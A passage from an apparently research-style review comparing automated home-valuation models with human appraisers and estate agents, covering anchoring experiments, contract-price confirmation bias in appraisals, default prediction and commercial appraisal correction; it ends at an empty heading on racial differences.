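Kennedy gives some evidence that a second model is worth having. In an AVMetrics study, the best model gave its lowest confidence scores to about 129,000 of its values. The second-best model produced high-confidence values for 38,000 of those homes, and those values did well in testing. The other 91,000 homes are natural candidates for a third model or an appraiser. AVMetrics has a commercial interest in this result because it sells rankings of this kind, but the result makes sense, since models with different data will have different gaps.

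Testing the whole cascade on new sales gives a fairer measure of its accuracy than reusing the sales that ranked its models, because part of the top model's score may be luck. Mercury Network's guide says this test is unnecessary, since a cascade only puts existing models in order. But suppose nine equally good models each value 80% of homes within 10% of the sale price in the long run, and a county has 100 test sales. If their results varied independently, the top model would score about 86% on average, purely by chance. Real models make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the lender would still expect too much of its first choice.

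## Experiments in which people revise a model's estimate

Experiments can show what happens when a person sees a model's estimate and may change it, whereas testing the model against sales shows only how accurate the model is. Researchers control what the person sees and can compare the revised estimate with the original. Only one of the experiments described here gave a model's estimates to property professionals. The others recruited members of the public, mostly online, so their results may not carry over to appraisers.

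### Thirteen professionals in Vienna

In *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis*, Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026) asked seven appraisers and six estate agents from one company to estimate the price per square metre of 15 flats in Vienna. The flats were new or newly refurbished, and developers had sold them in the second half of 2023. The experts worked at their own desks in May 2024. The model used boosted trees with 165 inputs and was trained on 21,736 sales from 2018 to 2022, so it had to forecast prices at least six months beyond its data.

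Each expert took three tests, in random order, with five different flats in each. In the same-data test, they saw only the model's inputs, such as distances to schools and local unemployment, in tables and charts. In the own-methods test, they had a map link with street views, nearby sales from 2022 and the district's price history. They could also use anything else except databases that would reveal the sale price. In the assisted test, they had those same materials plus the model's estimate, and then gave their own figure.

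| Test | Model's average error | Experts' average error | Cases where the expert was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | 10.5% | 18.3% | 24 of 65 |
| Own methods | 9.1% | 11.7% | 30 of 65 |
| Assisted | 13.8% | roughly 12% to 16% | 36 of 65 |

The range in the last row is an estimate. Its lower end follows from the results Kmen and colleagues describe for each flat, and its upper end from their finding that the gap between experts and model was smallest in the assisted test.

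Giving the experts the same data as the model put them at a disadvantage, because appraisers don't normally work from unemployment rates. The test in which they used their own methods is a fairer comparison, and the model was still somewhat more accurate on average. The model undervalued one unusual flat by almost 19%. All the experts undervalued it too, but more than half of them came closer than the model.

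The experts had an advantage because they knew how the market had moved in 2023, which the model had to predict. But an appraiser's judgment should matter least for the kinds of homes in the study. They were new flats sold by developers, so they had no leaking roofs or neglected kitchens, and the researchers had excluded sales that involved subsidies or extras such as cellars.

### Was the combination more accurate?

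Kmen and colleagues conclude that the experts were most accurate when they had the model's estimate. Their main evidence is that the experts beat the model in 36 of 65 cases in the assisted test, up from 30 when they used their own methods. But a person who moved each of the model's estimates slightly up or down at random would also beat it about half the time, and would have a nearly one in four chance of beating it in 36 or more of 65 cases.

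The count also leaves out the size of the errors. The experts' average error was probably slightly higher in the assisted test than when they used their own methods. The model's estimates may not be the cause, because each test used different flats, and the assisted test happened to include two that the model got badly wrong.

To make the tests more comparable, Kmen and colleagues removed the model's two worst estimates from each, which left the model's average error at about 5.5% in both. The experts' average error on the remaining flats was 9.1% with their own methods and 9.6% with the model's estimate, so on this comparison having the estimate made no real difference.

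Individual results varied much more. Eight of the 13 experts did better with the model's figure, and the median expert's error fell from 9.8% to 4.8%. One estimate that was 72% too high raised the group's average by 1.6 percentage points. Three experts cut their errors from between 15% and 18% to about 3% or 4%. The error of the expert with the best result in the own-methods test rose from 1.5% to 15.8%.

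Each of these figures covers only three flats, and someone who does exceptionally well on three flats will usually do worse on the next three, with or without a model. The figures therefore don't show that a model helps weak appraisers and distracts strong ones. Removing the model's worst estimates also removes the cases where a lender most needs a reviewer.

### Large changes and missed errors

The researchers told the experts that the estimate came from a human expert and could be off by 15% on average. In 10 of the 65 cases, an expert changed the estimate by more than 15%. Eight of those changes made it worse, and three experts made seven of those eight.

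One of the three, a junior expert, rejected a model estimate that was within 5% of a flat's price and overvalued the flat by 72%. On the next flat, the model's estimate was 31.5% too high, and the same person rejected it and came within 5% of the price. A second junior expert also valued that flat accurately. Kmen and colleagues suggest that the two may have known the property, used a different approach or been lucky.

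The experts were also poor at spotting when the model was wrong. On the first flat of the assisted test, the model's estimate was 21% too low, and most experts' final estimates were about 20% too low. Raising the model's figure by 15% would have cut the error to about 9%, but none of the 13 experts came within 10% of the price. The stated margin may have discouraged them from making larger changes.

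Eleven of the 13 experts were also wrong by more than 15% on the flat that the model overvalued by 31.5%. Their errors are weaker evidence of poor judgement, because the flat had sold for an unusually low price. If the buyer got a bargain, the experts who agreed with the model may have been right about the flat's market value.

A rule that limited reviewers to changes of 15% would have prevented eight bad changes here and two good ones. It would also stop an appraiser from correcting the value of a gutted house. A lender could instead ask for a second opinion or written evidence whenever a reviewer makes a large change.

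Kmen and colleagues disguised the model's estimate as a person's so that knowing it came from a machine wouldn't make the experts trust it too much or too little. The assisted test therefore shows how experts treat a colleague's estimate. They might defer more to a model with a good record, or less to one they see as a competitor.

The small number of flats is a bigger problem. All 13 experts valued the same five flats in each test, so one odd sale affected everyone's results. The 31.5% error alone added 6.3 percentage points to the model's average error. Kmen and colleagues call the study exploratory and ran no conventional significance tests on accuracy. The study is most useful as a record of how professionals behave when a model is wrong.

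### The pull of a number already seen

The experts' clustering around a figure that was 21% too low looks like anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987) reports the classic experiment on this effect with house prices. Estate agents and students toured a house in Arizona and received an information pack about it. The packs were identical except for the asking price, which the researchers set at one of four levels from $65,900 to $83,900.

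Agents who saw the lowest asking price valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at about $75,200. Dividing the $7,400 difference between their valuations by the $18,000 difference between the asking prices gives an anchoring index of 41%. The index would be zero if the agents had ignored the asking price and 100% if their valuations had moved one for one with it. The students' index was 48%, so professional experience reduced the effect only slightly, and walking through the house didn't prevent it.

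Later research has found similar effects. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. Filippova, in *Higher CV Worth the Price*, lists five more property experiments, published between 2000 and 2013, and calls the influence of anchoring robust.

Experiments on appraisers, as opposed to estate agents, have had mixed results. Diaz (1997) found no sign that appraisers working in a familiar area were swayed by an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. But when Diaz and Hansz (1997) asked appraisers to value a property in an unfamiliar area, an earlier valuation did influence them. This matters for lenders because a desktop reviewer who covers a whole region will often value homes in places they don't know well.

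Anchoring on a good model can make a reviewer more accurate, because the reviewer is in effect averaging the two estimates without meaning to. In the earlier example, the model's error is 10%, the reviewer's is 12% and the correlation between them is 0.3. If the reviewer ends up 41% of the way from their own estimate to the model's, their error falls to 9.2%. At 67%, it falls to 8.7%, as low as the best weighted average of the two estimates.

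The harm comes when the model is badly wrong. Suppose it values a gutted house at $355,000, and an appraiser who hadn't seen that figure would have said $250,000. With an index of 41%, the appraiser says $293,000, which is 17% too high. The gap that should have alerted the lender also shrinks, from $105,000 to $62,000. If the lender then averages the appraiser's figure with the model's, it counts the model's estimate twice.

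A lender can avoid this by having the reviewer record a value before seeing the model's. Several of the experiments with lay people used this order, which also let the researchers measure how much each person changed their estimate after seeing the model's.

### A photograph the model didn't have

Hemmer and colleagues tested whether people can improve a model's estimate when they have information that it lacks. They trained a model on the location, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms of American houses. Participants recruited online valued 15 detached houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the model's figure with a range around it, and then gave a final estimate. One group saw only the facts the model used, and the other also saw a photograph of the outside of the house. After removing outliers, the researchers had results for 101 people.

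| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People revising the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, people reduced the model's error by about $3,000, which could easily be chance. With it, they reduced the error by about $15,000, or 9%, which was statistically significant. Even with the photograph, their own estimates were much less accurate than the model's. This fits the earlier point that a less accurate reviewer can still help by knowing something the model doesn't.

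In the photograph group, always picking the closer of the two estimates, the participant's or the model's, would have improved on the model by $61,970 per house. Participants captured $27,860 of this, or 45%, but then lost $12,789, largely by changing the model's estimate on houses where it had been closer than their own. The photographs helped them judge when to trust their own estimates. The group without photographs captured 34% of its possible gain.

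The study used listing prices, which may limit what it shows about market value. An agent who sets an asking price has seen the house and may ask more if it looks attractive from the street. A photograph could therefore help people predict the asking price more than the sale price.

The model was also weak by current standards. Its average error was about 23% of the average price in the data, and it had no access to photographs, so the gain might be smaller with a newer model.

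### Telling people what the model can't see

Reviewers may not know which facts a model has already taken into account. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether telling them would help. Its 664 participants saw eight facts about each of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, along with an estimate from a model that used only five of those facts. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish.

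The researchers told one group nothing about this, told a second group once at the start, and reminded a third group with every house. For the first 12 houses, participants learned the true sale price after each estimate. The results come from the other 12 houses, for which participants got no feedback.

People's estimates were more accurate than the model's in all three groups, by an average of about $17,800 per house. The improvement was largest for those who got constant reminders, at about $20,200, compared with about $17,500 for those who got none, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among people with little experience of browsing homes for sale, those who got a single reminder made larger errors than those who got none. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the reminder led them to make adjustments without knowing how large these should be.

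Most participants had worked out which facts mattered anyway. About 62% mentioned using the number of bathrooms and 51% the materials rating, while only 4% mentioned heating, which added little to the model's accuracy. Keeping track was manageable with eight facts and a dozen practice houses, but an appraiser reviewing a model with 165 inputs might need reminders more.

The experiment made it easy for people to beat the model, because the researchers deliberately withheld useful facts from the model and gave participants a ready-made rating of the house's quality. An appraiser would have to judge the quality first, and could get it wrong.

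Without that kind of advantage, people may do worse than the model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants could accept a model's house price or enter their own. They tended to make larger errors when they entered their own price than when they accepted the model's, whether they saw all ten facts about a house or only seven. But participants chose when to reject the model, so the two sets of errors come from different houses. Some of the difference could arise because people rejected the model's price more often on houses that were hard for everyone to value.

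### Catching the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reviewers who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors, in a series of experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted the prices of New York flats, first on their own and then with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its formula, with the weight on each input, while others saw only the result.

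People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting what the model would say about a new flat, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely than people who couldn't see the formula. They were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, for instance on a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers attribute this to information overload and say that participants who were busy reading the formula paid less attention to the flat's odd features.

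This gives lenders a reason to be careful with software that breaks an estimate down by feature, because a reviewer reading the breakdown has less time to check the facts behind it. Holstein and colleagues note that a simple warning that a home is unlike those the model learned from seems more promising. A lender could add such a warning cheaply, since it only requires comparing the home's features with the model's training data.

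Kmen and colleagues describe an experiment by McGrath and colleagues (2020) in which 190 people predicted monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a model's help. Participants generally stayed closer to the model's predictions when they saw the uncertainty around them. That helps only if the stated uncertainty is right. If it is too small, people could trust the model too much, and the 15% margin in Vienna may have kept experts from correcting a 21% error.

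### Which information and explanations help

Two models with similar accuracy may not be equally useful to a reviewer. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two models of house prices in Ames, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. They then asked 421 people to value 12 houses each, first alone and then with one of the models.

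Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales. The first model used all six facts, with random noise added to keep it from being too accurate. The second used only the four that participants could understand. The first model's estimates therefore gave participants more new information.

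The first model reduced people's average error slightly more than the second, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. The difference calculated from the unrounded figures is 0.3 points, or about $1,100 on a $400,000 home.

The form of the explanation made a larger difference. Some participants saw a standard breakdown of how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the estimate. With the first model, this reduced their error by 5.9 points, about the same reduction as with no explanation. Others saw the same breakdown with highlights on the features where the model had information that people tended to miss, and their error fell by 6.9 points. With the second model, which had less of that information, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.3 points.

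Guo and colleagues built this advantage into their experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept. An appraiser would already know what a recent remodelling is worth, so highlighting it might not help. To design useful highlights for appraisers, a lender would first have to collect appraisers' independent estimates and find out what they miss.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) later used the same data to examine whether people need to see the model's estimate at all. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, they trained a program to choose, for each house, among the person's first guess, either model's estimate, and a revised guess made with a model's help. Always using the better model gave an average error of 13.4%. The program reduced this to 10.5%, although it chose a revised guess in fewer than 3% of cases.

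When the researchers made revisions expensive, the program stopped requesting them, and its error stayed at about 10.6%. Almost all the gain came from choosing well among estimates that people and models had made independently. If this held for appraisers, a lender would do better to get an appraiser's independent estimate and choose between it and the model's than to ask the appraiser to revise the model's.

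The study simulated people's revised guesses, so it may understate what real revisions would add. Although the test used new participants, the data cover only 240 houses, each valued about 22 times. The program may have learned which estimate was best for particular houses, which it couldn't do for a home it had never seen.

In interviews for *Comparables XAI* (2026), five property professionals said they were willing to try AI tools, though one wouldn't trust a prediction without an explanation. They preferred explanations that used comparable sales and adjustments, as in their own work, because they could check these quickly. Some worried that a version of the explanation that moved from one home to another through hypothetical homes in between would add uncertainty. A familiar format could help an appraiser spot a badly chosen comparable, but it could also make a wrong value seem credible,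 and interviews can't show which effect is larger.

### What changes with real appraisers and real visits

None of these experiments gave an appraiser a model's estimate and then sent them into the home, which is the situation in which a reviewer has most to contribute. An exterior photograph helped lay people in the Karlsruhe study, so a visit by a trained appraiser could plausibly help more, especially with older houses. But Northcraft and Neale's agents visited the house, and their valuations still shifted towards the asking price.

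Appraisers also work under different conditions from participants in the online studies, who stood to gain a few dollars or pounds for accuracy and had no client to please. An appraiser has a client and can lose a licence. The experiments can show that people tend to follow a wrong figure or make needless changes, but not how often appraisers do so when a loan depends on the result.

We can also learn little from lay participants about how large a correction an appraiser would make. Training should help appraisers judge the size of a correction, though in Vienna even experienced professionals sometimes moved a good estimate far in the wrong direction.

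A lender could run a better experiment on its own loans. For homes that are about to sell, it could choose at random which appraisers see the model's figure before their visit and which see it only after recording a value, and withhold the contract price from both groups. It would need many more homes than the Vienna study had. If absolute errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across homes, it would need about 390 homes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in average error.

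## Appraisals and models compared with sale prices and loan defaults

Researchers can use mortgage and sales records to compare millions of appraisals made for real loans with model estimates, sale prices and loan defaults. But the records rarely show an appraiser reviewing a model's estimate, so they can help a lender judge how accurate an appraiser is, but not how that appraiser would react to a model's figure. Kmen and colleagues note that even direct comparisons of experts, models and combinations of the two are rare.

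Purchases present a more basic obstacle because the lender normally tells the appraiser the contract price. *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas* (Bogin and Shui, 2019) cites three studies in which 90% to 95% of appraisals were at or above that price. Most appraisals are also close to it, which makes them look very accurate. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) updates a 2017 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It compares the contract price with the appraisal and with an estimate from Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's own model for 1.3 million mortgage applications from 2013 to 2015.

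| Compared with the contract price | Appraisals | Model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 55.8% | 9.7% |
| Within 5% | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| Within 10% | 97.5% | 74.7% |
| Below the price | 6.4% | 66.4% |

An appraiser who simply copied the contract price would do even better on this test, with no error. But the lender already knows that price and needs to find out whether it is reasonable. If the appraiser confirms a price of $400,000 for a home worth $360,000, the measured error is zero, even though the lender has less protection than it expects.

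The model looks worse partly because it didn't use the contract price and partly because its estimates lagged behind a rising market. In a subset of these applications, contract prices averaged 3.9% above the model's estimates, and correcting for recent local price growth removed nearly all of that gap.

### Why so few appraisals fall below the price

Appraisers have good reason to give weight to the contract price. Suppose an appraiser's own estimate has an error of 12%, prices scatter by 6% around market value, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate combined estimate then gives the contract price a weight of 0.8 and the appraiser's own estimate a weight of 0.2. If the appraiser's own estimate is $380,000 and the contract price is $400,000, the combined estimate is $396,000. Even unbiased appraisals should therefore cluster near the contract price.

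If appraisers were simply treating the sale price as evidence of value, their appraisals should also fall just below it about as often as just above it. In the data that Calem and colleagues studied, 25.6% of appraisals were within 1% above the price, 29.5% matched it exactly, and only 0.7% were within 1% below it. Treating the price as evidence can't explain such a sharp break.

The rule for calculating the loan-to-value ratio offers an explanation. Because the lender must use the lower of the price and the appraised value, a low appraisal can force the buyer to find a larger deposit or accept a costlier loan, and the sale may collapse. Calem and colleagues assume that the appraiser, who depends on repeat business, weighs this risk against the harm from misreporting:

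cost = d(r − a)² + b × max(p − r, 0)

Here a is the appraiser's best estimate, p is the contract price and r is the reported value. The size of the penalty for misreporting is set by d, and b is the penalty for each dollar the report falls below the price. If the best estimate is at or above the price, the appraiser reports it unchanged. If it is below the price, setting the derivative to zero gives r = a + b/(2d), so the appraiser adds a fixed amount to the best estimate but stops at the contract price.

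If that fixed amount is $10,000 and the contract price is $400,000, the appraiser reports:

| Best estimate | Reported value |
|---|---|
| $415,000 | $415,000 |
| $394,000 | $400,000 |
| $380,000 | $390,000 |

When an appraisal exactly matches a price of $400,000, the lender knows only that the appraiser's best estimate was between $390,000 and $400,000. An appraisal above the price still gives the appraiser's best estimate, and one below the price is a strong warning because the best estimate was even lower.

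The rule understates property values even when appraisers are unbiased. If appraisals and prices both equal market value on average, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10%, the lower of the two will average about 4% below market value. Calem and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio from the contract price and treating the appraisal as separate information about the loan. That would remove much of the appraiser's reason to confirm the price.

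They tested their explanation by looking at loans where a low appraisal would be most harmful. Mortgage insurance becomes more expensive when the loan-to-value ratio passes thresholds such as 80%, 90% and 95%. If a buyer is borrowing exactly 80% of the price, any appraisal below the price pushes the loan past the threshold, while a buyer borrowing 81% has some room before the next one. Appraisals fell below the price in 5.2% of applications at 80%, compared with 10.1% at 79% and 9.3% at 81%. The model's estimates showed no similar dip. Buyers at the thresholds seemed to bid slightly less, but too little to explain the difference.

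In 2009, regulators tried to reduce the pressure on appraisers with a code that separated lenders' loan staff from the appraisal process. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell from 98% just before the housing crash to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. The code may have helped for a while, but appraisers still saw the contract price and had the same reason to confirm it.

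Appraisers also differ in how readily they confirm a sale price. Calem and colleagues excluded appraisals above the price and tried to predict which of the rest would match it exactly. Their model explained about 5% of the variation using features of the loan, home and area, and 19% once they added the appraiser's identity. A lender could use its own records to find appraisers whose values almost always match the price.

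### The same home appraised twice

Eriksen and colleagues compared appraisals made with and without a known contract price, using 2012 to 2015 appraisals of 8,533 homes that Fannie Mae had acquired through foreclosure. Fannie Mae hired an appraiser to value each home before marketing it. Once a buyer had agreed a price, the buyer's lender ordered another appraisal, from an appraiser who knew that price. Both appraisers visited the home, on average 82 days apart, and nobody altered it in between. The sample includes sales that later fell through, including those stopped by a low appraisal.

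| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the contract price | 45% | 93% |
| Exactly at the contract price | 3% | 19% |
| Within 10% of the contract price | 61% | 84% |
| Average gap from the contract price | −1.0% | +4.0% |
| Comparables used, on average | 6.4 | 3.8 |

When appraisers knew the price, their appraisals were 5.7% higher on average. Correcting for the rise in local prices between the two visits reduces the difference to 4.2%, or about $6,500 on the average home in the sample. In the published version of the paper, Eriksen and colleagues estimated the difference at 4.2% to 8.3%.

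The reports also show how appraisers reached the higher values. Both groups chose comparables that had sold for an average of about 8% more than the contract price, because foreclosed homes are often among the cheapest in their area. Appraisers who didn't know the contract price adjusted this average down to 2.3% above that price, while those who knew it adjusted only to 5.9% above.

The clearest difference was in how appraisers weighted the adjusted prices. Appraisers who knew the contract price nearly always gave more weight to the higher figures if a plain average fell short of it, but rarely did so if the average already reached it. Appraisers who didn't know the price showed no such difference. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019) later found, in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, that uneven weighting lifted an additional 23% of appraisals to the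 contract price or above. Appraisers were also more likely to bias values for loan officers and estate agents they worked with often.

Foreclosed homes are unusual, so Eriksen and colleagues also examined about 3.75 million appraisals for home purchases in general. Of these, 92.4% were at or above the contract price, and appraisers adjusted and weighted comparables in much the same way as they did for the foreclosed homes. The homes in this group had no earlier appraisal, so the 4.2% estimate applies only to the foreclosed homes.

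### How reliable the inspections were

The paired appraisals also test the argument that an appraiser who visits a home has better information than a model. The two appraisers gave the same home the same condition grade only 56% of the time and the same quality grade 60% of the time. They disagreed about the number of bedrooms in 9% of homes and reported floor areas that differed by more than 1% in 59%. The appraiser who knew the price tended to give slightly better grades, but most of the disagreement was unrelated to the price. Eriksen and colleagues suspect that the definitions of the grades are unclear or that appraisers don't follow them.

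An appraiser's report of a ruined interior is still useful to a lender, but a one-grade difference in condition is weak evidence for changing a model's estimate, because another appraiser might well have given a different grade.

Some inconsistencies in appraisals look deliberate. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, examined 3.5 million loan applications from 2013 to 2017 and found that 98% of properties had at least one of seven features reported inconsistently. According to a summary of the research, *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, some appraisers seemed to understate a comparable's features when the contract price of the home they were valuing was above a model's estimate. This inflates the comparable's adjusted price and could raise the home's appraised value. Among highly leveraged borrowers, those whose appraisals had such inconsistencies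 were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

### How accurate appraisers are without the price

When appraisers didn't know the contract price, 61% of their values fell within 10% of it. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 12%, the figure assumed for the reviewer in the earlier example of combining two estimates.

In the data from Calem and colleagues, the model was within 10% of the price for 75% of homes, a higher share than the appraisers achieved. But those homes were ordinary purchases, and the foreclosed homes the appraisers valued are probably harder to value, so this doesn't show that the model would have been more accurate than the appraisers on the same homes. The appraisers also had an advantage, because Fannie Mae used their values to help market the homes. Those values may have influenced the asking price and, through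 it, the contract price.

Sklarz and Miller (2017), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Confidence Scoring*, describe a comparison of models and appraisals on the same homes. A relocation company had several thousand homes appraised between 2009 and 2011 to help set their asking prices, so the appraisers had no contract price to refer to. On average, the models came closer than the appraisals to the eventual sale prices. However, the research was for the company's internal use, and Sklarz and Miller wrote about it for Collateral Analytics, which sells valuation models. The comparison is some evidence that models could match appraisers even then, but an independent test would be more convincing.

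Eriksen and colleagues suggest withholding the contract price from appraisers. Appraisals would then be further from sale prices on average, and lenders might think that appraisers had become less accurate. But lenders would have an independent opinion to compare with the price, and could decide how much weight to give each. Fannie Mae acknowledges that it isn't currently clear how far appraisals provide a meaningful check on risk.

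### Which value predicts default

Loan defaults are a test that an appraiser can't pass by copying the sale price. If a home is worth less than the buyer paid, the buyer has less equity than the loan-to-value ratio suggests and is more likely to default, so a valuation that is low compared with the price should predict more defaults.

Calem and colleagues tested this on 918,585 purchase loans made between 2003 and 2009. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 120 days behind within three years, and 4.5% of the loans did. They analyzed the appraisal and the model's estimate together, allowing for the loan-to-value ratio, the borrower's credit score and debts, and later changes in local house prices. The table shows the increase in the default rate, in percentage points, when a valuation is roughly 10% lower relative to the price.

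| Loans | Lower model estimate | Lower appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Appraisal at or below the price | 0.43 | No detectable link |
| Appraisal above the price | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The model's estimate predicted default better than the appraisal did in every group, and its advantage was largest where the appraiser had the most reason to raise the value. But the effects are modest. Across all loans, when the model's estimate is 10% lower, the expected default rate rises from 4.5% to about 4.8%. Borrowers default for many reasons that have little to do with the home's value, including job loss and illness.

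Loans whose appraisal exactly matched the sale price defaulted 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points more often than comparable loans, a bigger difference than the one associated with a model estimate 10% lower. Appraisals above the price still added some information to the model's estimate, which gives a lender some reason to use both.

The test probably understates how useful appraisals are, because it includes only loans that went ahead. A low appraisal that stopped a sale or led the seller to cut the price may have prevented a default, but the data can't show this. Only 2% of the loans had an appraisal below the final price. In the journal version of the paper, Calem, Kenney and colleagues (2021) say that appraisals also prevent fraudulent transactions. A lender that replaced appraisals with models because models predict default better could lose these benefits.

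### Refinancing, where there is no contract price

Unlike in a purchase, the appraiser in a refinancing has no contract price to confirm. The owner and loan officer put an estimate of the home's value on the application, but the rules bar lenders from sharing it with the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little studied 9 million refinancing appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and found that about 7% matched this estimate exactly. They conclude that coincidence and rounding can't explain so many matches, so some appraisers probably learned the figure anyway.

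Even so, 7% is far below the 30% of purchase appraisals that exactly match the contract price. Some appraisers matched the owner's estimate much more often than others, and loans on the homes they appraised defaulted slightly more often. But matching the estimate didn't make a loan more likely to close, which doesn't fit well with the idea that appraisers do it to help loans close.

For these loans, ratios based on appraisals ranked borrowers by default risk about as well as ratios based on a model. Appraisals did slightly better when the appraiser didn't routinely match the owner's estimate, and models did only minimally better when the appraiser did. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little conclude that bias hurts the appraisals about as much as random error hurts the model's estimates.

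Together, the purchase and refinancing results suggest that appraisers' knowledge of the contract price is a large part of the problem and their skill a smaller part. But the purchase loans include the housing boom and crash and mostly predate the 2009 code, while all the refinancing appraisals came after it. Better rules or a calmer market could therefore explain some of the difference between the results.

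### Rural homes

Appraisals exceed contract prices by more in rural areas. Bogin and Shui, economists at FHFA, studied appraisals for 420,370 rural purchases between late 2012 and early 2016. About 25% were more than 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% in urban areas.

They interpret this as greater bias, but rural appraisers may be no more willing to inflate values. With few similar sales nearby, an appraiser's best estimate is more likely to be far from the price in either direction. If appraisers everywhere raise low values to the contract price and leave high ones alone, rural areas will have more appraisals well above the price even if the pressure on appraisers is the same.

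Bogin and Shui then built several models to see whether any could provide an unbiased alternative. They trained the models on 80% of the purchases and tested them on the rest. A random forest, which averages many regression trees grown on different samples of the data, did best. It explained 72% of the variation in prices, compared with 68% for ordinary regression. Boosted trees did no better than regression.

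The random forest still made large errors. An error of one standard deviation would put a typical $220,000 home at about $296,000 or $163,000. With errors of that size, a lender would gain little from replacing a biased appraisal with the model's estimate. The study can't show whether the appraisers or the model were more accurate, because only the appraisers knew the contract price.

The models also depended on appraisers, since their inputs, including ratings of condition and quality, came from appraisal reports. When Bogin and Shui restricted the random forest to basic facts such as age, bedrooms and bathrooms, it explained only 49% of the variation, and an error of one standard deviation would put the $220,000 home at about $330,000 or $147,000. A rural lender may benefit from paying someone to visit the home and record what is there, even if a model then sets the value.

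Adding one urban sale for every two rural ones raised the share of price variation that the random forest explained to 90%. The improvement is surprisingly large and the other methods didn't show it, so a lender should test the result on new sales before relying on it.

More recently, *Assessing the Explanatory Power of Dwelling Condition in Automated Valuation Models* (Oust, Westgaard and colleagues, 2025) found that inspection data on a home's condition helped both simple and complex models explain prices. The condition of the bathroom mattered a lot, while the condition of the doors and roof mattered little. An inspector with limited time could therefore concentrate on the rooms that affect the price most, although a lender also needs to know about a failing roof.

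### Estate agents in Oslo

*The Predictability of House Prices* (Birkeland, D'Silva and colleagues, 2021) compares a model with local estate agents on 1,979 homes that sold in Oslo in the first quarter of 2018. The model combined several machine-learning methods with repeat sales and comparables. Its median error was 5.4%, and more than 96% of its estimates were within 20% of the sale price. Birkeland and colleagues judged the model a workable valuation tool overall, but the agents were more accurate when the market was stable.

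The comparison may make the agents look more accurate than they were. Their figures were the advertised prices, so buyers saw them before bidding, and the experiment with agents in Arizona shows how strongly an asking price can influence what people think a home is worth. Suppose a home's market value is 4 million kroner and the agent advertises it at 4.2 million. If the advertisement raises the sale price by 40% of the difference, the home sells for 4.08 million. The agent's figure then appears 3% too high instead of 5%, and a model's estimate of exactly 4 million appears 2% too low.

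Agents may also advertise below the price they expect, to attract more bidders, which would make them look less accurate than they are. A fairer test would use a private estimate that the agent recorded before listing the home. The Oslo result is also dated, because models have improved since 2018. It fits the idea that people who know individual homes can value them more accurately than a model when prices aren't changing quickly, but agents selling a home have different incentives from an appraiser valuing it for a lender.

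### Commercial property

Large investors such as pension funds have their commercial properties appraised every quarter, so researchers can find appraisals that predate the agreed sale price. *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals* (Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues, 2023) examined 7,133 American sales from 1997 to 2021. In the initial sample, the appraisal from the quarter before the sale equalled the sale price in 47% of cases, because the parties had already settled the price and the owner recorded it as the property's value. Deppner and colleagues therefore used appraisals from two quarters before the sale.

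Sale prices differed from these earlier appraisals by 11.1% on average, from 8.6% for apartment buildings to 12.5% for industrial property. Appraisals also lagged behind the market. Prices averaged 5% above appraisals when the market was rising and 13% below them during the downturn of 2008 and 2009. A lender therefore can't assume a human reviewer will spot a turn in the market.

Deppner and colleagues then trained boosted trees to predict each appraisal's error from 50 facts about the property, its location, its income and the economy. In this approach, software corrects a person's valuation, the reverse of an appraiser reviewing a model. The correction reduced the average difference from 11.1% to 9.25% and removed most of the bias. Apartments had the largest relative improvement, from 8.6% to 6.8%.

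This improvement relied partly on hindsight. The inputs included economic and market data up to the quarter of the sale, which the appraiser couldn't have known six months earlier. The researchers also mixed years when they split the sales into training and test groups, so the software could learn about the 2009 crash from other sales that year. For 2009 sales, the software cut the average difference from 22.8% to 12.8%, which a lender could hardly have achieved at the time.

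Some of the improvement would probably remain in a test where the software was trained only on data from earlier years. Location contributed nearly 40% of the software's explanatory power, and differences between neighbourhoods change more slowly than the economy. If appraisers repeatedly undervalue buildings in one district, a lender can use past sales to detect this and correct the next appraisal there.

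## Differences by race in appraisals and in model estimates

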